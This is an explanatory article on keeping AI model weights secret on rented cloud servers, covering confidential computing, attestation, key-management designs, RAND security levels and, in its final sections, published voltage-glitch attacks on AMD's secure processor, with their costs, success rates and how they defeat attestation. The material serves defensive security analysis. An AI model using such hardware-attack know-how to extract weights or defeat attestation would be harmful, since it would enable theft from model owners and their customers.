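# Model weights on rented servers: voltage glitch attacks, confidential computing and the rogue administrator

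## Who can reach the weights, and what confidential computing adds

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Companies that train such models often run them on a cloud provider's servers, and the provider's staff could try to copy the weights. Confidential computing is a family of hardware features meant to prevent that. The processor keeps a program's memory encrypted against everything else on the machine, including the owner's software, and can prove to a remote party which program it has loaded.

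Anthropic itself rents servers on a large scale. According to Ji's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*, it has exclusive use of more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI, at SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis. SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), gives the price as $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 and mentions capacity at a second site. Amazon remains Anthropic's primary cloud provider, and Google and Microsoft have agreed to supply more capacity, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic turns to SpaceX for Claude capacity*. A host can also be a competitor. In a post quoted by Upstox, Elon Musk said Colossus 1 was leased out because SpaceXAI had already moved its own training to Colossus 2.

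A rented server involves three parties. The model owner trained the model and wants to keep its weights secret. The host owns and operates the hardware. The user sends questions or documents to the model and wants both the input and the output to stay private. In the ideal arrangement Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, neither the model owner nor the user has to trust anyone else involved. The host also has a reason to want this, because it can then assure its customers that it has no access to what they run.

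Disk encryption protects the weights in storage, and network protocols such as TLS protect them on the way to the server, but neither protects them while the model runs. To produce an answer, the processor multiplies the user's input, in numerical form, by the weights, and it needs their actual values to do so. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted numbers without decrypting them, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in 2025 that such methods were not yet usable at the scale and speed that AI requires. A server therefore has to work with a decrypted copy of the weights for as long as it serves the model, and their secrecy depends on who else can read that copy.

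### Three kinds of insider

On a rented server, the first person who might reach the weights is whoever controls the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual machines, each of which looks to its tenant like a separate computer. The hypervisor starts and pauses virtual machines, copies their state, moves them between servers and assigns each one its physical memory. In the conventional design, it can also read and write everything inside them. The processor maker AMD (2016) described the consequence in slides on its memory encryption: "Cloud users must fully trust the cloud hoster."

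Hosts respond with background checks, access audits and segmented networks. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a technical primer from the vendor Confidential.ai, objects that such controls are administrative. They restrict who can read a tenant's memory but do not remove the ability to read it.

An insider's power depends on their level of access. A *remote administrator* controls a server's software and firmware but cannot physically touch the machine. On an ordinary virtual machine, this person can scan memory for the weights, insert code into the running system, or alter the software before it starts. Cloud staff can also use the control plane, a set of management interfaces, to duplicate, reconfigure or shut down services and change their security policies. An outside hacker who takes over the hypervisor gains much the same access.

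An *on-site insider* can open or handle the server, and may be a technician with no password to anything on it. AMD's slides list what physical access made possible: probing the connection between processor and memory, installing a device that reads memory directly, and freezing memory modules before stealing them, since cold modules hold their contents for longer. Someone who opens the server can also alter its hardware by adding a circuit board or disturbing a chip's power supply, which software permissions do not control.

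The *provider as an institution* has the powers of both, and some that few employees hold alone. It chooses the hardware and the building, writes the access rules and employs the people who read the logs. It may also run the key management service (KMS), which holds the key to the encrypted weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a host in that position could bypass the service's policies and decrypt the weights.

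A provider may act by choice or under an order from a court or government. Such an order adds little to its technical power but weakens a restraint on using it. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) treats the data centre as a disinterested party because a provider that tampered with its own machines would lose far more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain. This argument is plausible for decisions by the company's management, but it is much weaker for an employee, who can keep the gain while the employer bears the loss, or for a company under a legal order, which may not be free to weigh the losses at all.

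### Memory encryption and the secure processor

The basic unit of confidential computing is the trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-protected area designed to keep its memory unreadable to the rest of the machine, including the hypervisor. Debugging tools do not work inside it, and it can produce signed proof of the code it contains. A confidential VM is a whole virtual machine that runs as a TEE. AMD's current version is SEV-SNP, and Intel's is TDX.

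In AMD's version, as Asad and colleagues describe it, an encryption engine sits in the memory controller, on the same chip as the processor cores. Data are readable inside the chip. The engine encrypts them when they leave for the memory modules and decrypts them when they return, using a different key for each virtual machine. The encryption also depends on the memory address, so identical data at two addresses look different. An administrator who dumps a confidential VM's memory or a technician who steals the modules gets ciphertext.

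The secure processor, a small separate ARM core on the same chip, manages the keys. It starts before the main cores and runs its own firmware. It generates a key for each virtual machine from a hardware source of random numbers and passes the key to the memory controller over a connection that the hypervisor cannot use. The hypervisor requests the launch or migration of a virtual machine through a narrow set of commands but, as WikiChip notes, has no access to the key values. This design places a great deal of trust in the secure processor, because anyone able to run their own code on it could access the memory of the virtual machines it protects. Buhren and Krachenfels (2021) therefore chose it as their target in *One Glitch to Rule Them All*.

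A hypervisor could tamper with a virtual machine's encrypted memory without decrypting it, because it chooses which physical page is behind each address and could replace a page with an older copy. AMD's first version, SEV, had no defence against this and also left the processor's registers, which hold the values in immediate use, readable whenever the virtual machine paused. Its successor, SEV-ES, encrypted the registers. SEV-SNP then added a table that records, for every 4-kilobyte page of physical memory, which virtual machine owns the page and the address where it belongs. The hardware checks this table whenever the virtual machine uses its private memory. If the hypervisor substitutes a different page, the new entry lacks a mark that only the virtual machine can set, so the access fails and the virtual machine should shut itself down.

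The hypervisor can still stop the virtual machine or deny it resources. It can also see when the machine pauses and which memory pages it uses, and read whatever the machine puts in shared memory to communicate with the outside. Large models run mainly on GPUs, and because these are separate devices, the protection has to extend to the GPUs too.

### One attestation, step by step

Confidential computing helps a model owner only if they can tell that it is switched on, since a dishonest host could start an ordinary virtual machine and call it confidential. Attestation is the procedure by which the hardware supplies evidence that the virtual machine is confidential.

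On an AMD server it begins with a measurement. While the host loads the virtual machine's initial contents page by page, the secure processor computes a running hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any of its inputs changes. If *d*ᵢ is the fingerprint after page *i*, then, in simplified form,

*d*ᵢ = SHA-384(*d*ᵢ₋₁, SHA-384(pageᵢ), addressᵢ, typeᵢ, permissionsᵢ)

where SHA-384 is a standard hash function. Each value incorporates the one before it, so a single altered byte, a page at the wrong address or two pages in the wrong order will all give a different final result. The measurement typically covers the firmware, the core of the operating system and its start-up files. It does not cover what the virtual machine loads afterwards from disk or network, and in the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic sketch, that includes the weights.

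The model owner then sends the virtual machine a fresh random number. The virtual machine creates a public and a private key and asks the secure processor for an attestation report. With the request it sends 64 bytes that it chooses, for example a hash of the random number and the new public key. The secure processor combines these with the measurement, the firmware versions, the chip's identity and settings such as whether debugging is off, and signs the result with the chip's endorsement key. The chip derives this key from secrets fixed at manufacture and from the firmware versions, so each chip has its own key and a firmware update produces a new one. The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old report. The public key lets the model owner open an encrypted connection that ends inside that virtual machine.

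The signature can be trusted only if the endorsement key belongs to an AMD chip, which the model owner can verify through a chain of certificates. AMD's root key signs an intermediate key for each processor family, and the intermediate key signs a certificate for each chip's endorsement key at each firmware version. The owner can download all of these from AMD, but Asad and colleagues advise keeping a known-good copy of the root key, since an attacker on the network could otherwise substitute a false one. The owner should also check AMD's list of revoked certificates.

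The model owner's software then verifies the report's signature and checks its contents. The measurement must equal one that the owner calculated in advance, debugging must be off, the firmware must be no older than a set minimum, and the 64 bytes must match the expected value. Calculating the measurement in advance is hard because every build of the software must be identical byte for byte, and even a different timestamp in one file changes the result. If every check passes, the KMS can release the key to the weights. Intel's sequence is broadly the same, with Intel's certificates at the end of the chain.

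### What a valid report leaves open

A report that passes these checks is evidence that a genuine AMD chip, with known firmware, started a virtual machine from known code. It does not show that the code is free of flaws or that nobody has broken into the virtual machine since. The model owner can at least work on those problems by auditing the code and keeping it small.

The attestation report doesn't show where the machine is or who can touch it. Rezabek and colleagues point out that an operator can run a certified workload on hardware in its own custody, and a remote verifier will receive the same valid evidence as it would from a guarded data centre. The chip's identity number identifies only the processor, so it doesn't show the machine's location. AMD also offers cloud providers an alternative signing key whose certificates omit the number, because some of them dislike having their chips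 fingerprinted. An earlier workshop paper, *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025), proposed that attestation should include evidence that the machine is in a trusted cloud data centre.

Location matters because confidential computing protects against only some physical attacks. As Asad and colleagues read the design, it is meant to protect against the host as operator of the hypervisor, but it depends on the host, as keeper of the hardware, to refrain from invasive attacks on the running machine. The same company usually fills both roles. The design resists the theft of memory modules by an on-site insider, because modules from a machine that is switched off yield only ciphertext. It is not meant to resist an insider who probes the memory bus of a running machine or disturbs its voltage, so the host's own locks and guards have to deal with those attacks.

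*Attestable Audit* (2026), a proposal for checking proprietary software without disclosing it, therefore concludes that the machine should belong to a neutral third party with no incentive to attack either side. It names cloud providers as the natural candidates, provided that they qualify as neutral. A host that trains competing models is hard to consider neutral.

### AMD's promise of 2016

AMD's original claim did not make this distinction between software and hardware. *AMD Memory Encryption* (Kaplan, Powell and Woller, 2021), the revised edition of the company's April 2016 white paper, still states that even a malicious administrator at a cloud data centre "would not be able to access the data in a hosted VM".

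Kaplan and colleagues assume an attacker who may run malware in the hypervisor and may also have physical access to the machine, "including to the DRAM chips themselves" (DRAM is the server's working memory). One page of AMD's August 2016 slides lists both an administrator scraping memory and a thief freezing memory modules as attacks the technology defends against. In a second set of slides from the same day, AMD (2016) promised protection from "administrator tampering".

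AMD's white paper described more protection than SEV initially provided. SEV as AMD first described it had neither encrypted registers nor the table that detects swapped pages, and researchers later exploited both gaps. The white paper's wording is more cautious elsewhere, where it refers to "additional assurances", and it excludes denial of service. But its sentence about the administrator sets no conditions on where the administrator is or what tools they bring. Read literally, the sentence covers both remote administrators and on-site insiders, and experiments can test it against both.

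## Published designs for serving and storing weights

Memory encryption protects weights once they are inside a confidential VM, but the model owner also needs a way to get them there without letting the host read them. Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic published a reference design for this in June 2025, and later proposals have built on it. The paper sets out principles and components rather than a running system, and *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper on serving language models with commercially available TEEs, describes it as high-level.

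### From the model owner to the protected machine

In this design the weights reach a rented server in five steps.

1. The model owner encrypts the weights before uploading them. In the common arrangement, called envelope encryption, a data key encrypts the weights and a second key, which stays in the KMS, encrypts the data key. The encrypted weights can then sit in the host's ordinary cloud storage.
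2. The host starts a program called the loader inside a TEE. The loader contains no secrets, because anyone who obtained its code could extract them. It can communicate only through a single channel to helper programs that the host runs.
3. The loader creates a temporary pair of keys and obtains an attestation report that includes the public one. Through the helper programs, it opens an encrypted connection to the KMS and sends the report and the encrypted data key.
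4. The KMS verifies the report's signature and checks that the measurement belongs to an approved loader. It then recovers the data key, encrypts it with the loader's public key and sends it back. The host carries this message but cannot open it.
5. The loader recovers the data key, decrypts the weights inside the TEE and begins to answer requests. If the GPU has confidential-computing features of its own, the weights travel to it in encrypted form.

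No person needs to receive the key. A rule in the KMS determines which programs may receive it, so an attacker who cannot steal the key may try to satisfy or change the rule.

The loader has to decrypt the weights, so the model owner needs to know that it does nothing with them beyond running the model. Auditing the source code is not enough if the host then compiles it, since the host could add code during the build. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's main remedy is a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the same source and compares the results.

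If the KMS still accepts a retired loader with a known flaw, an attacker can start that loader, let it receive the key in the normal way and then exploit the flaw. The model owner therefore has to remove each retired loader from the approved list.

Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* applies the same idea to containers, the standard packages for distributing cloud software. The model owner encrypts and signs a container image that holds the weights, which stays unreadable until it reaches an attested TEE. This makes distribution easier, but whoever controls the release of the key still decides where the weights can be decrypted.

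### Three places for the KMS

Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three locations for the KMS. With any of them, an insider who defeats the TEE or its attestation can reach the weights. The table shows who could get the key another way.

| Location of the KMS | Insiders at the host | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| The host's own cloud service | Staff with control of the KMS; the provider as an institution | Anyone who takes over the model owner's cloud account |
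| A machine the model owner controls | None | The model owner's administrators |
| Inside the TEE | None | None |

The host's own key management service (KMS) is the most convenient option, partly because some cloud KMS products have built-in support for attestation rules. Pattern Labs and Anthropic illustrate the danger with an intruder who takes over a model owner's administrator account at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. The intruder finds the encrypted weights in storage, identifies the key that protects them and edits the policy to grant themselves permission to decrypt, without having to attack the trusted execution environment.

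The host can do the same without stealing an account if it runs the KMS. Its own software then checks the attestation report, and it can alter that software or skip the check. Because it already stores the encrypted weights, it would then have everything it needs to decrypt them on any machine, outside the processor's protections.

A remote administrator who controls one of the host's servers, or a technician who can open it, can't get the key from a host-run key management service without separate rights over that service. The host can restrict those rights further, much as AWS guarantees that its operators have no access to its Nitro servers. But the model owner must then trust the host to police itself, which confidential computing was supposed to make unnecessary.

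Running the KMS on the model owner's own machine removes the host from the decision to release keys. But the owner then has to build a secure service, connect it to the host's data centre over an outside network and write software that validates attestation reports correctly. A mistake in that validation could let a malicious loader pass. The owner also has to actually control the machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic allow for placing it with a different cloud provider, but warn that any outside party running a KMS protected only by software policies can technically use it to decrypt. A second provider would still need to obtain the encrypted weights from the first.

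A KMS running inside a TEE can generate the key and keep it there, so even the model owner's staff cannot read it. This arrangement is the strongest against people with passwords but the hardest to operate. Some current TEEs have no permanent storage, so a restart would erase the key. One workaround is to keep a TEE running continuously and hold the key in its encrypted memory. The KMS also depends completely on the TEE hardware for its security, so an on-site insider who can break the TEE does not have to attack a separate, better-guarded machine.

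### Storage, serving and the period before encryption

Stored weights are much easier to protect than weights in use, because an encrypted file doesn't need a TEE and its key can be kept elsewhere. For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the KMS offline until a server has to load the weights.

A service with many users can't keep its weights locked away like this. Every server that runs the model needs the data key when it starts and must stay connected to the outside to receive questions and return answers. Each server added to meet demand requires another key release and gives an insider another machine on which to attack a decrypted copy.

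The reference design covers only the running of a finished model. If training takes place outside a TEE, the weights sit unencrypted on the training servers, and an insider there could copy them before the model owner encrypts them. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the model owner can either harden the training servers and destroy the unencrypted copy afterwards, or train the model inside a TEE as well. They leave the design of confidential training to other work, and note that careless backups can also defeat the protection.

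This is a large omission for a company that trains on rented hardware. Jang reports in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that Anthropic trains and deploys its models on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia. A TEE that protects the finished model in one data centre does nothing about a copy somebody made in another during training.

### A terabyte of weights and a 32-byte key

The weights and the key differ enormously in size, and this affects how a thief could remove each of them. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up

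10¹² × 1 byte = 1 terabyte.

An ordinary 256-bit key takes up 256 ÷ 8 = 32 bytes, about 31 billion times less.

A connection running at 10 gigabits per second can carry a terabyte of weights in about 13 minutes. But a model's answers are small compared with its weights, so the owner can restrict outgoing data severely without stopping the service. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the research organisation RAND (2024), proposes building a limit into the hardware, for instance with low-capacity cables, and gives the example of a yearly total of 5% of the size of the weights. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 1.6 kilobytes per second, and a full copy would take 20 years.

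The real margin is smaller. RAND points out that a model often still works well with each weight cut to four bits, which halves the data a thief needs to 500 gigabytes. That would take ten years to steal. A quarter of the weights might also be enough to provide dangerous capabilities, because some models consist of many partly independent sections. A quarter of the four-bit copy is 125 gigabytes, which would take two and a half years. RAND therefore advises planning as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are. Some of the experts it consulted considered such limits extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and damaging to legitimate work.

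The same limit does almost nothing to protect the key, because 32 bytes can leave in about a fiftieth of a second at 1.6 kilobytes per second. This matters most when the thief works for the host. Pattern Labs and Anthropic allow the encrypted weights to sit in ordinary cloud storage, outside the TEE, so the host may already have the terabyte of encrypted data and lack only the key. RAND is stricter at the level where it introduces the hardware limit, allowing the weights to be stored only in physically separate, protected installations. Without a rule like that, a limit on outgoing data mainly defends against outsiders and the model owner's own employees.

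Encrypted copies are also worth stealing even if the thief can't decrypt them yet. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "harvest now, decrypt later". The thief keeps the file until someone breaks into the KMS, finds a weakness in the encryption or builds a sufficiently powerful quantum computer. Re-encrypting the host's copy with a new key doesn't protect a copy that has already been stolen. Destroying the old key prevents a later break-in at the KMS from exposing the stolen copy, which is a good reason to avoid using one key for many copies or keeping a key indefinitely. Stolen weights lose commercial value as newer models appear, but a model that could help someone build a weapon may remain dangerous for much longer.

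### What RAND asks of confidential computing

RAND's report, which draws on interviews with more than 30 experts, defines five security levels by the attackers that each should stop. SL1 should stop amateurs, and SL2 should stop professional hackers looking for easy targets. SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders such as disgruntled employees. SL4 should withstand the standard operations of leading state-backed groups, and SL5 the highest-priority operations of the most capable states.

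Confidential computing first appears at SL4, where RAND recommends it "when available" and attaches three conditions:

- The TEE must include protection against physical attacks.
- The key that encrypts the weights must originate inside the TEE and stay there.
- The TEE must run only audited, signed code that outputs the model's responses and nothing else, including the weights and the key.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that the condition on the key effectively requires a KMS inside the TEE. By that reading, a company that keeps its key in a cloud provider's KMS does not reach SL4, however good its confidential VMs are.

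RAND stated in 2024 that confidential computing on GPUs did not meet the condition on physical attacks, which is the one that concerns an on-site insider. It also considered the technology not yet ready for production, although the experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was a strategic next step. RAND doubted that a standard cloud service could meet its SL4 storage rules. At a minimum, the model owner's hardware would need its own room.

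One of the two ways RAND offers to store weights at SL5 is on a network with no outside connection, from which no more than 50 gigabytes may leave each month. At that rate, a full copy of a one-terabyte model could leave in 20 months. This is faster than the 5% a year allowed at SL4, but the SL4 limit on continuous connections still applies at SL5, and several people must approve each extraction from the isolated network.

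The other option is a device modelled on the hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant box that companies use for their most valuable cryptographic keys. A version for AI would hold the weights, permit only inference and limited fine-tuning, and have a case built to resist advanced physical attacks. RAND expected services for the public to need such devices, but it knew of no existing example and concluded that SL5 was not achievable at the time.

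Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, describes the 2025 paper as going beyond RAND's brief directions. The paper does so for software, where it is far more specific about loaders, keys and policies, but it adds little on physical attacks. It lists these attacks among the possible flaws of a TEE and says that some such risks may be outside the threat model.

### Guidance since 2024

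The most detailed successor is the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, published it in March 2026. The draft acknowledges contributions from security chiefs at Anthropic and OpenAI but notes that this does not imply endorsement.

Their draft moves the protected boundary from the confidential VM to the AI chip. Data would arrive encrypted, and the chip would decrypt them only after blocking the rest of the server from accessing the chip's memory. It would encrypt the results before restoring access. The draft also calls for tamper protection wherever unencrypted data exist, including the parts of the chip that do the arithmetic, and suggests that a chip could erase its secrets when it detects an attack. It keeps a hardware limit on outgoing data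 as a last resort, but gives no figure and leaves each organisation to set one based on the size of its model.

Thiergart and colleagues find that current products are inadequate. On Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, memory isolation and code verification depend on a TEE in the server's main processor, so a failure there can also affect the GPU. They also note that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. Two years after RAND made physical protection a condition, the equipment on sale still did not offer it. Because hardware features take years to develop, they urge AI companies to negotiate with chip makers early.

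The draft is only partly relevant to a company that serves customers from a rented data centre, because it describes an isolated network for developing models and using them internally, and prohibits connections to outside networks. It still includes no equivalent of the HSM-like device that RAND proposed for public services.

Some newer guidance is less careful about physical access. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, a short entry in a later guide, repeats a claim by Vaultody, a digital-asset security company, that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access". The entry lists AMD's SEV and Intel's TDX among off-the-shelf solutions. A reader could conclude that these products already meet the condition that RAND's 2024 report found unmet on GPUs. The 2024 report is better on this point because it distinguishes between what a TEE should resist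 and what existing TEEs do resist.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the framework to research methods and design knowledge. These can leak through a short conversation, and no TEE can contain them. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach the top level.

Estimates of how far companies have progressed are mostly informed guesswork. In *Security*, an undated talk on protecting data centres and weights, the speaker said that no company states its security level publicly, but estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few beginning on parts of SL4. If that is right, most of these companies had not yet reached the level at which RAND introduces confidential computing.

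### Who uses these designs

By late 2026 the components were ordinary commercial products. Google Cloud tells customers they can turn on confidential computing "with a few clicks and no code changes". It is harder to tell who uses these components to keep proprietary weights from a host, because most companies that advertise confidential AI promise to protect their users' data rather than model weights.

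Google's Gemini models are the clearest case of a leading developer placing its weights on other people's premises. Google Distributed Cloud runs a version of Google's cloud in a customer's own data centre, so Google owns the model and the customer has physical custody of the machines. In August 2025 SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the platform supported confidential computing on both processors and GPUs. According to SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers*, Gemini was generally available there on installations with no outside connection and still in preview on connected ones. Early customers included Singaporean government agencies and the Japanese telecommunications company KDDI. In a separate announcement, Nvidia said Gemini was in preview on the same platform with its Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra GPUs.

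The main promise in these announcements is that nobody can see the customer's prompts and fine-tuning data. Enterprise AI World's *NVIDIA and Google Cloud Bring Agentic AI Reasoning to Enterprises* adds that model owners can protect against unauthorised access and tampering. The Pattern Labs and Anthropic design has the same purpose, but a claim that a product supports a feature is weaker evidence than an account of how the feature works in practice. The announcements establish that Google sells the product, but not that every installation withholds the key to Gemini's weights until it has received a valid attestation report.

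Apple's Private Cloud Compute is a larger project with a different purpose. It runs Apple's AI features when a phone or computer cannot. In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced the system's extension to Google Cloud, its first use of third-party data centres. The protection combines Nvidia GPUs, Intel processors with TDX, and Google's Titan security chip, according to InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026). Fierce Network's *Apple tries to prove trust is portable* reports that Apple keeps "complete control" of the software. Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* lists the system's stated principles, including that nobody has privileged access while it runs.

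The companies' statements do not make clear when the service began. Google Cloud (2026) said that the two companies had already built the platform. Nvidia's post on Apple's expansion said that its GPUs "are now used" there, but also that they "will support" Apple's models, and Fierce Network reported that Apple "will begin" running work on Google's servers. The June announcements therefore show that the platform was finished, but not how much traffic it carried. They are also weak evidence about hiding weights from a host. By Nvidia's account, Apple and Google built the models together, so Google may already know much of what a rival host would want to steal.

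Cohere, which develops language models for businesses, documents a product called Model Vault Encrypted that runs in confidential VMs with Nvidia GPUs in confidential-computing mode. The product's stated aim is to protect customers' prompts and responses, including from Cohere itself. The customer's software verifies the attestation before sending any data. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* says that the cloud operator cannot read the VM's memory, which should also protect the weights there. Cohere lists side-channel and physical attacks as remaining risks.

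At least one supplier markets weight protection as a product. The cloud company Corvex launched Secure Model Weights in March 2026, according to BriefGlance's *Corvex Launches Hardware-Enforced AI Model Protection for Third-Party Clouds*. The product verifies the hardware through attestation before decrypting a model, much as in the Pattern Labs and Anthropic design. The launch doesn't show that any leading laboratory relies on the product.

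Anthropic co-wrote the reference design, but the paper does not say that Claude runs on such a system. Adopting the design everywhere would be difficult, because Claude runs on several clouds and several kinds of chip. Google's AI chips, TPUs, did not yet support confidential computing when Jang wrote. Jang argues that the weights are only as secure as the least secure chip or data centre, so one well-protected group of servers would not be enough.

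OpenAI's position is also uncertain. Nvidia reports that OpenAI runs some of its most demanding work, including part of ChatGPT, on Blackwell systems at Google Cloud. Those GPUs support confidential computing, but using them doesn't show that OpenAI has switched it on or tied its keys to attestation. The forum post *private ai clouds are the future of inference* gave a probability of about 70% that both OpenAI and Anthropic would launch such systems by mid-2027, so its author evidently regarded them as still to come.

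### The signing key behind every design

All these designs rely on attestation, which depends on a signing key inside the hardware staying secret. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list the theft of that key among the risks of their system, because a thief could use it to forge attestation reports. Given a forged report, a correctly working KMS would send the data key to a program outside any TEE. Moving the KMS from the host's cloud to the model owner's machine would not help, since the forged report would pass the same checks there. A KMS inside a TEE has a similar weakness, because the model owner needs attestation to know that the TEE is genuine before entrusting the weights to it.

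Pattern Labs and Anthropic make the service provider responsible for guaranteeing that the signing key has not leaked. This is awkward when the provider is the party that the model owner is trying not to trust. On an AMD server, the host even has custody of the chip that contains the endorsement key. Thiergart and colleagues likewise rely on identity keys fixed in the chip at manufacture, which they say give it an "unforgeable identity". If someone with access to the chip can extract such a key, they can forge the identity, and the KMS's log will record the theft as an ordinary release to an approved loader.

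## Voltage glitch experiments on AMD's secure processor

An endorsement key should never leave its chip. Researchers in Berlin and Potsdam first extracted private endorsement keys in 2019, from three Zen 1 chips, the first generation of AMD's Epyc server processors to support SEV (Buhren, Werling and Seifert, 2019, *Insecure Until Proven Updated*). A programming error in how the secure processor checked the signatures on its own firmware let them load an altered version, which they used to read the keys.

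Remote administrators, as well as on-site insiders, could carry out this attack. The secure processor's firmware is stored in a flash memory chip on the motherboard. Someone at the machine could rewrite that chip directly. On some boards, a remote administrator could rewrite it through the manufacturer's update mechanism, which either did not check signatures or let the administrator turn the check off.

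AMD confirmed the flaw and released corrected firmware, but Zen 1 chips would still load any older version that AMD had signed, so an attacker could reinstall the flawed version. AMD told the researchers that this was possible because no update could change the first boot stage. But an update could change which signing key the chip trusted, which would block all the old firmware. Buhren and colleagues examined ten firmware images from five motherboard makers and found no sign that AMD had changed the key.

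They also criticised the endorsement key. On Zen 1 it stayed the same for the life of the chip, so installing corrected firmware did not invalidate a key that had already leaked. They proposed making the key depend on the firmware version, and AMD adopted a similar scheme in SEV-SNP, which arrived with Zen 3. By 2021 this defence against leaked keys was available on AMD's newest server chips, and the published firmware flaw affected only the oldest.

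### One comparison in the first boot stage

Buhren and Krachenfels, with Hans Niklas Jacob and Jean-Pierre Seifert of the Technische Universität Berlin, then asked how a fault attack on the secure processor would affect SEV. In a fault attack, the attacker disturbs the chip's physical conditions so that even correct code gives a wrong result. When the supply voltage drops for an instant, a processor may flip a bit, garble an instruction or skip one.

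They aimed at the earliest security check that an AMD server makes. When the machine powers on, the secure processor first runs a short program from read-only memory (ROM), which is part of the silicon. The program loads a public key, *K*, from the flash chip on the motherboard. It then performs two tests, which in simplified form are:

1. hash(*K*) = *h*, where *h* is a fingerprint that AMD built into the ROM.
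2. verify(*K*, *F*, *s*) = true, where *F* is the next piece of firmware and *s* is the signature on it.

The first test shows that *K* belongs to AMD, and the second shows only that the holder of *K*'s private half signed *F*. Firmware that passes both tests then checks the next piece, and so on up to the SEV firmware, which handles memory keys and attestation reports.

If an attacker puts their own key on the flash chip, the ROM program's first check normally fails and the machine stops. But if a glitch makes the program treat that failure as a success, it continues with the attacker's key. The later signature checks work correctly but accept the altered firmware, because the attacker has signed it with the matching private key. Zen 3 uses a second key, stored in the next boot stage, to verify the SEV firmware, but an attacker who has replaced that stage controls the second key too.

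A firmware update can't repair the first stage because the ROM program runs before the chip loads anything an update could change. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, also describe this stage as unchangeable after manufacture. The comparison itself has no bug to fix. A more defensive program could make a glitch less likely to succeed, but AMD could only build it into new chips.

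Earlier voltage attacks on Intel processors disturbed the protected program while it ran. Buhren and Krachenfels borrowed much of their hardware approach from one of these, VoltPillager, but found several advantages in attacking the secure processor instead. If a glitch crashes the chip, the attacker can restart it and try again without first setting up a confidential VM. After a single success, the attacker can reliably decrypt VM memory, whatever operating system or application the VM runs.

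### Three chips and several hundred thousand attempts

The team attacked one Epyc processor from each of the three generations that supported SEV at the time. They needed physical access to the motherboard to attach a small controller and rewrite the flash chip. The controller cost about $30 and the device for rewriting the flash chip about $12. The total of about $42 excludes the server, the computer that directed the attempts and the team's expertise.

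| Processor | Successes in all attempts | Successes with the final settings | Success rate with the final settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epyc 7281 (Zen 1) | 144 of 110,382 | 36 of 18,309 | 0.197% |
| Epyc 7272 (Zen 2) | 17 of 15,459 | 6 of 3,467 | 0.173% |
| Epyc 72F3 (Zen 3) | 170 of 486,695 | 6 of 4,653 | 0.129% |

Almost every attempt failed, either because the chip correctly rejected the key or because the glitch crashed it. This hardly matters to an attacker, since each attempt took just over three seconds and the equipment could keep restarting the machine unattended. At about 1,100 attempts an hour, the Zen 3 rate gives

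1,100 × 0.00129 ≈ 1.4 successes an hour,

or one about every 42 minutes. Buhren and Krachenfels report an average wait of 46.5 minutes for Zen 3 and 13.5 minutes for Zen 1. The same calculation for Zen 1 gives 28 minutes, about twice the reported figure. They caution that the successes were unevenly spread over time, so the rates do not reliably predict the longest wait. The final rates for Zen 2 and Zen 3 also rest on only six successes each.

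Finding the right settings for a new chip took about half an hour of manual work, followed by an automated search that first succeeded within six hours on every chip tested. The team could prepare the Zen 3 target in under four hours. The specialists who developed the method achieved these times, and a technician trying it for the first time would probably need longer.

### Reading a confidential VM on the attacked server

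SEV includes a debugging command that lets the hypervisor obtain a decrypted copy of a VM's memory. The firmware should refuse the command unless the customer allowed debugging when the VM started. Buhren and Krachenfels removed this check from the latest SEV firmware then available and loaded the altered version on a Zen 2 server. The host could then decrypt a VM's memory even if the customer had not allowed debugging. The altered firmware could do this without breaking the encryption because the secure processor already holds the key.

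The customer's attestation check still passes. The measurement covers the initial contents of the VM, which the attacker has not changed. The customer's policy still forbids debugging, although the firmware no longer enforces it. The signature on the report comes from the endorsement key of a real AMD chip. The report includes firmware version numbers, but these identify the firmware only if the secure processor has checked AMD's signature on the firmware, and the glitch defeats that check. A KMS that follows the rules in the Pattern Labs and Anthropic design would therefore release the data key to a VM that the host can read.

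This attack requires physical access to the server, to install the controller and rewrite the flash chip, and control of the hypervisor, to issue the debugging command. One person might have both, but where the host gives these kinds of access to different staff, an on-site insider would need a remote administrator's help.

Timing also limits the attacker, because the glitch works only while the server is starting, and a restart ends any VM running on it. An insider therefore can't use the glitch to open a confidential VM that is already running. They have to prepare a server first, then start the customer's VM on it or move the VM there from another machine. For a model owner, the risk comes with each new server the host supplies.

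The controller also has to stay in the machine, because the ROM program repeats its check at every start. Buhren and Krachenfels note that the controller is small enough to fit inside a standard server case. A host could look for signs of it, including an extra circuit board and an unusually slow start.

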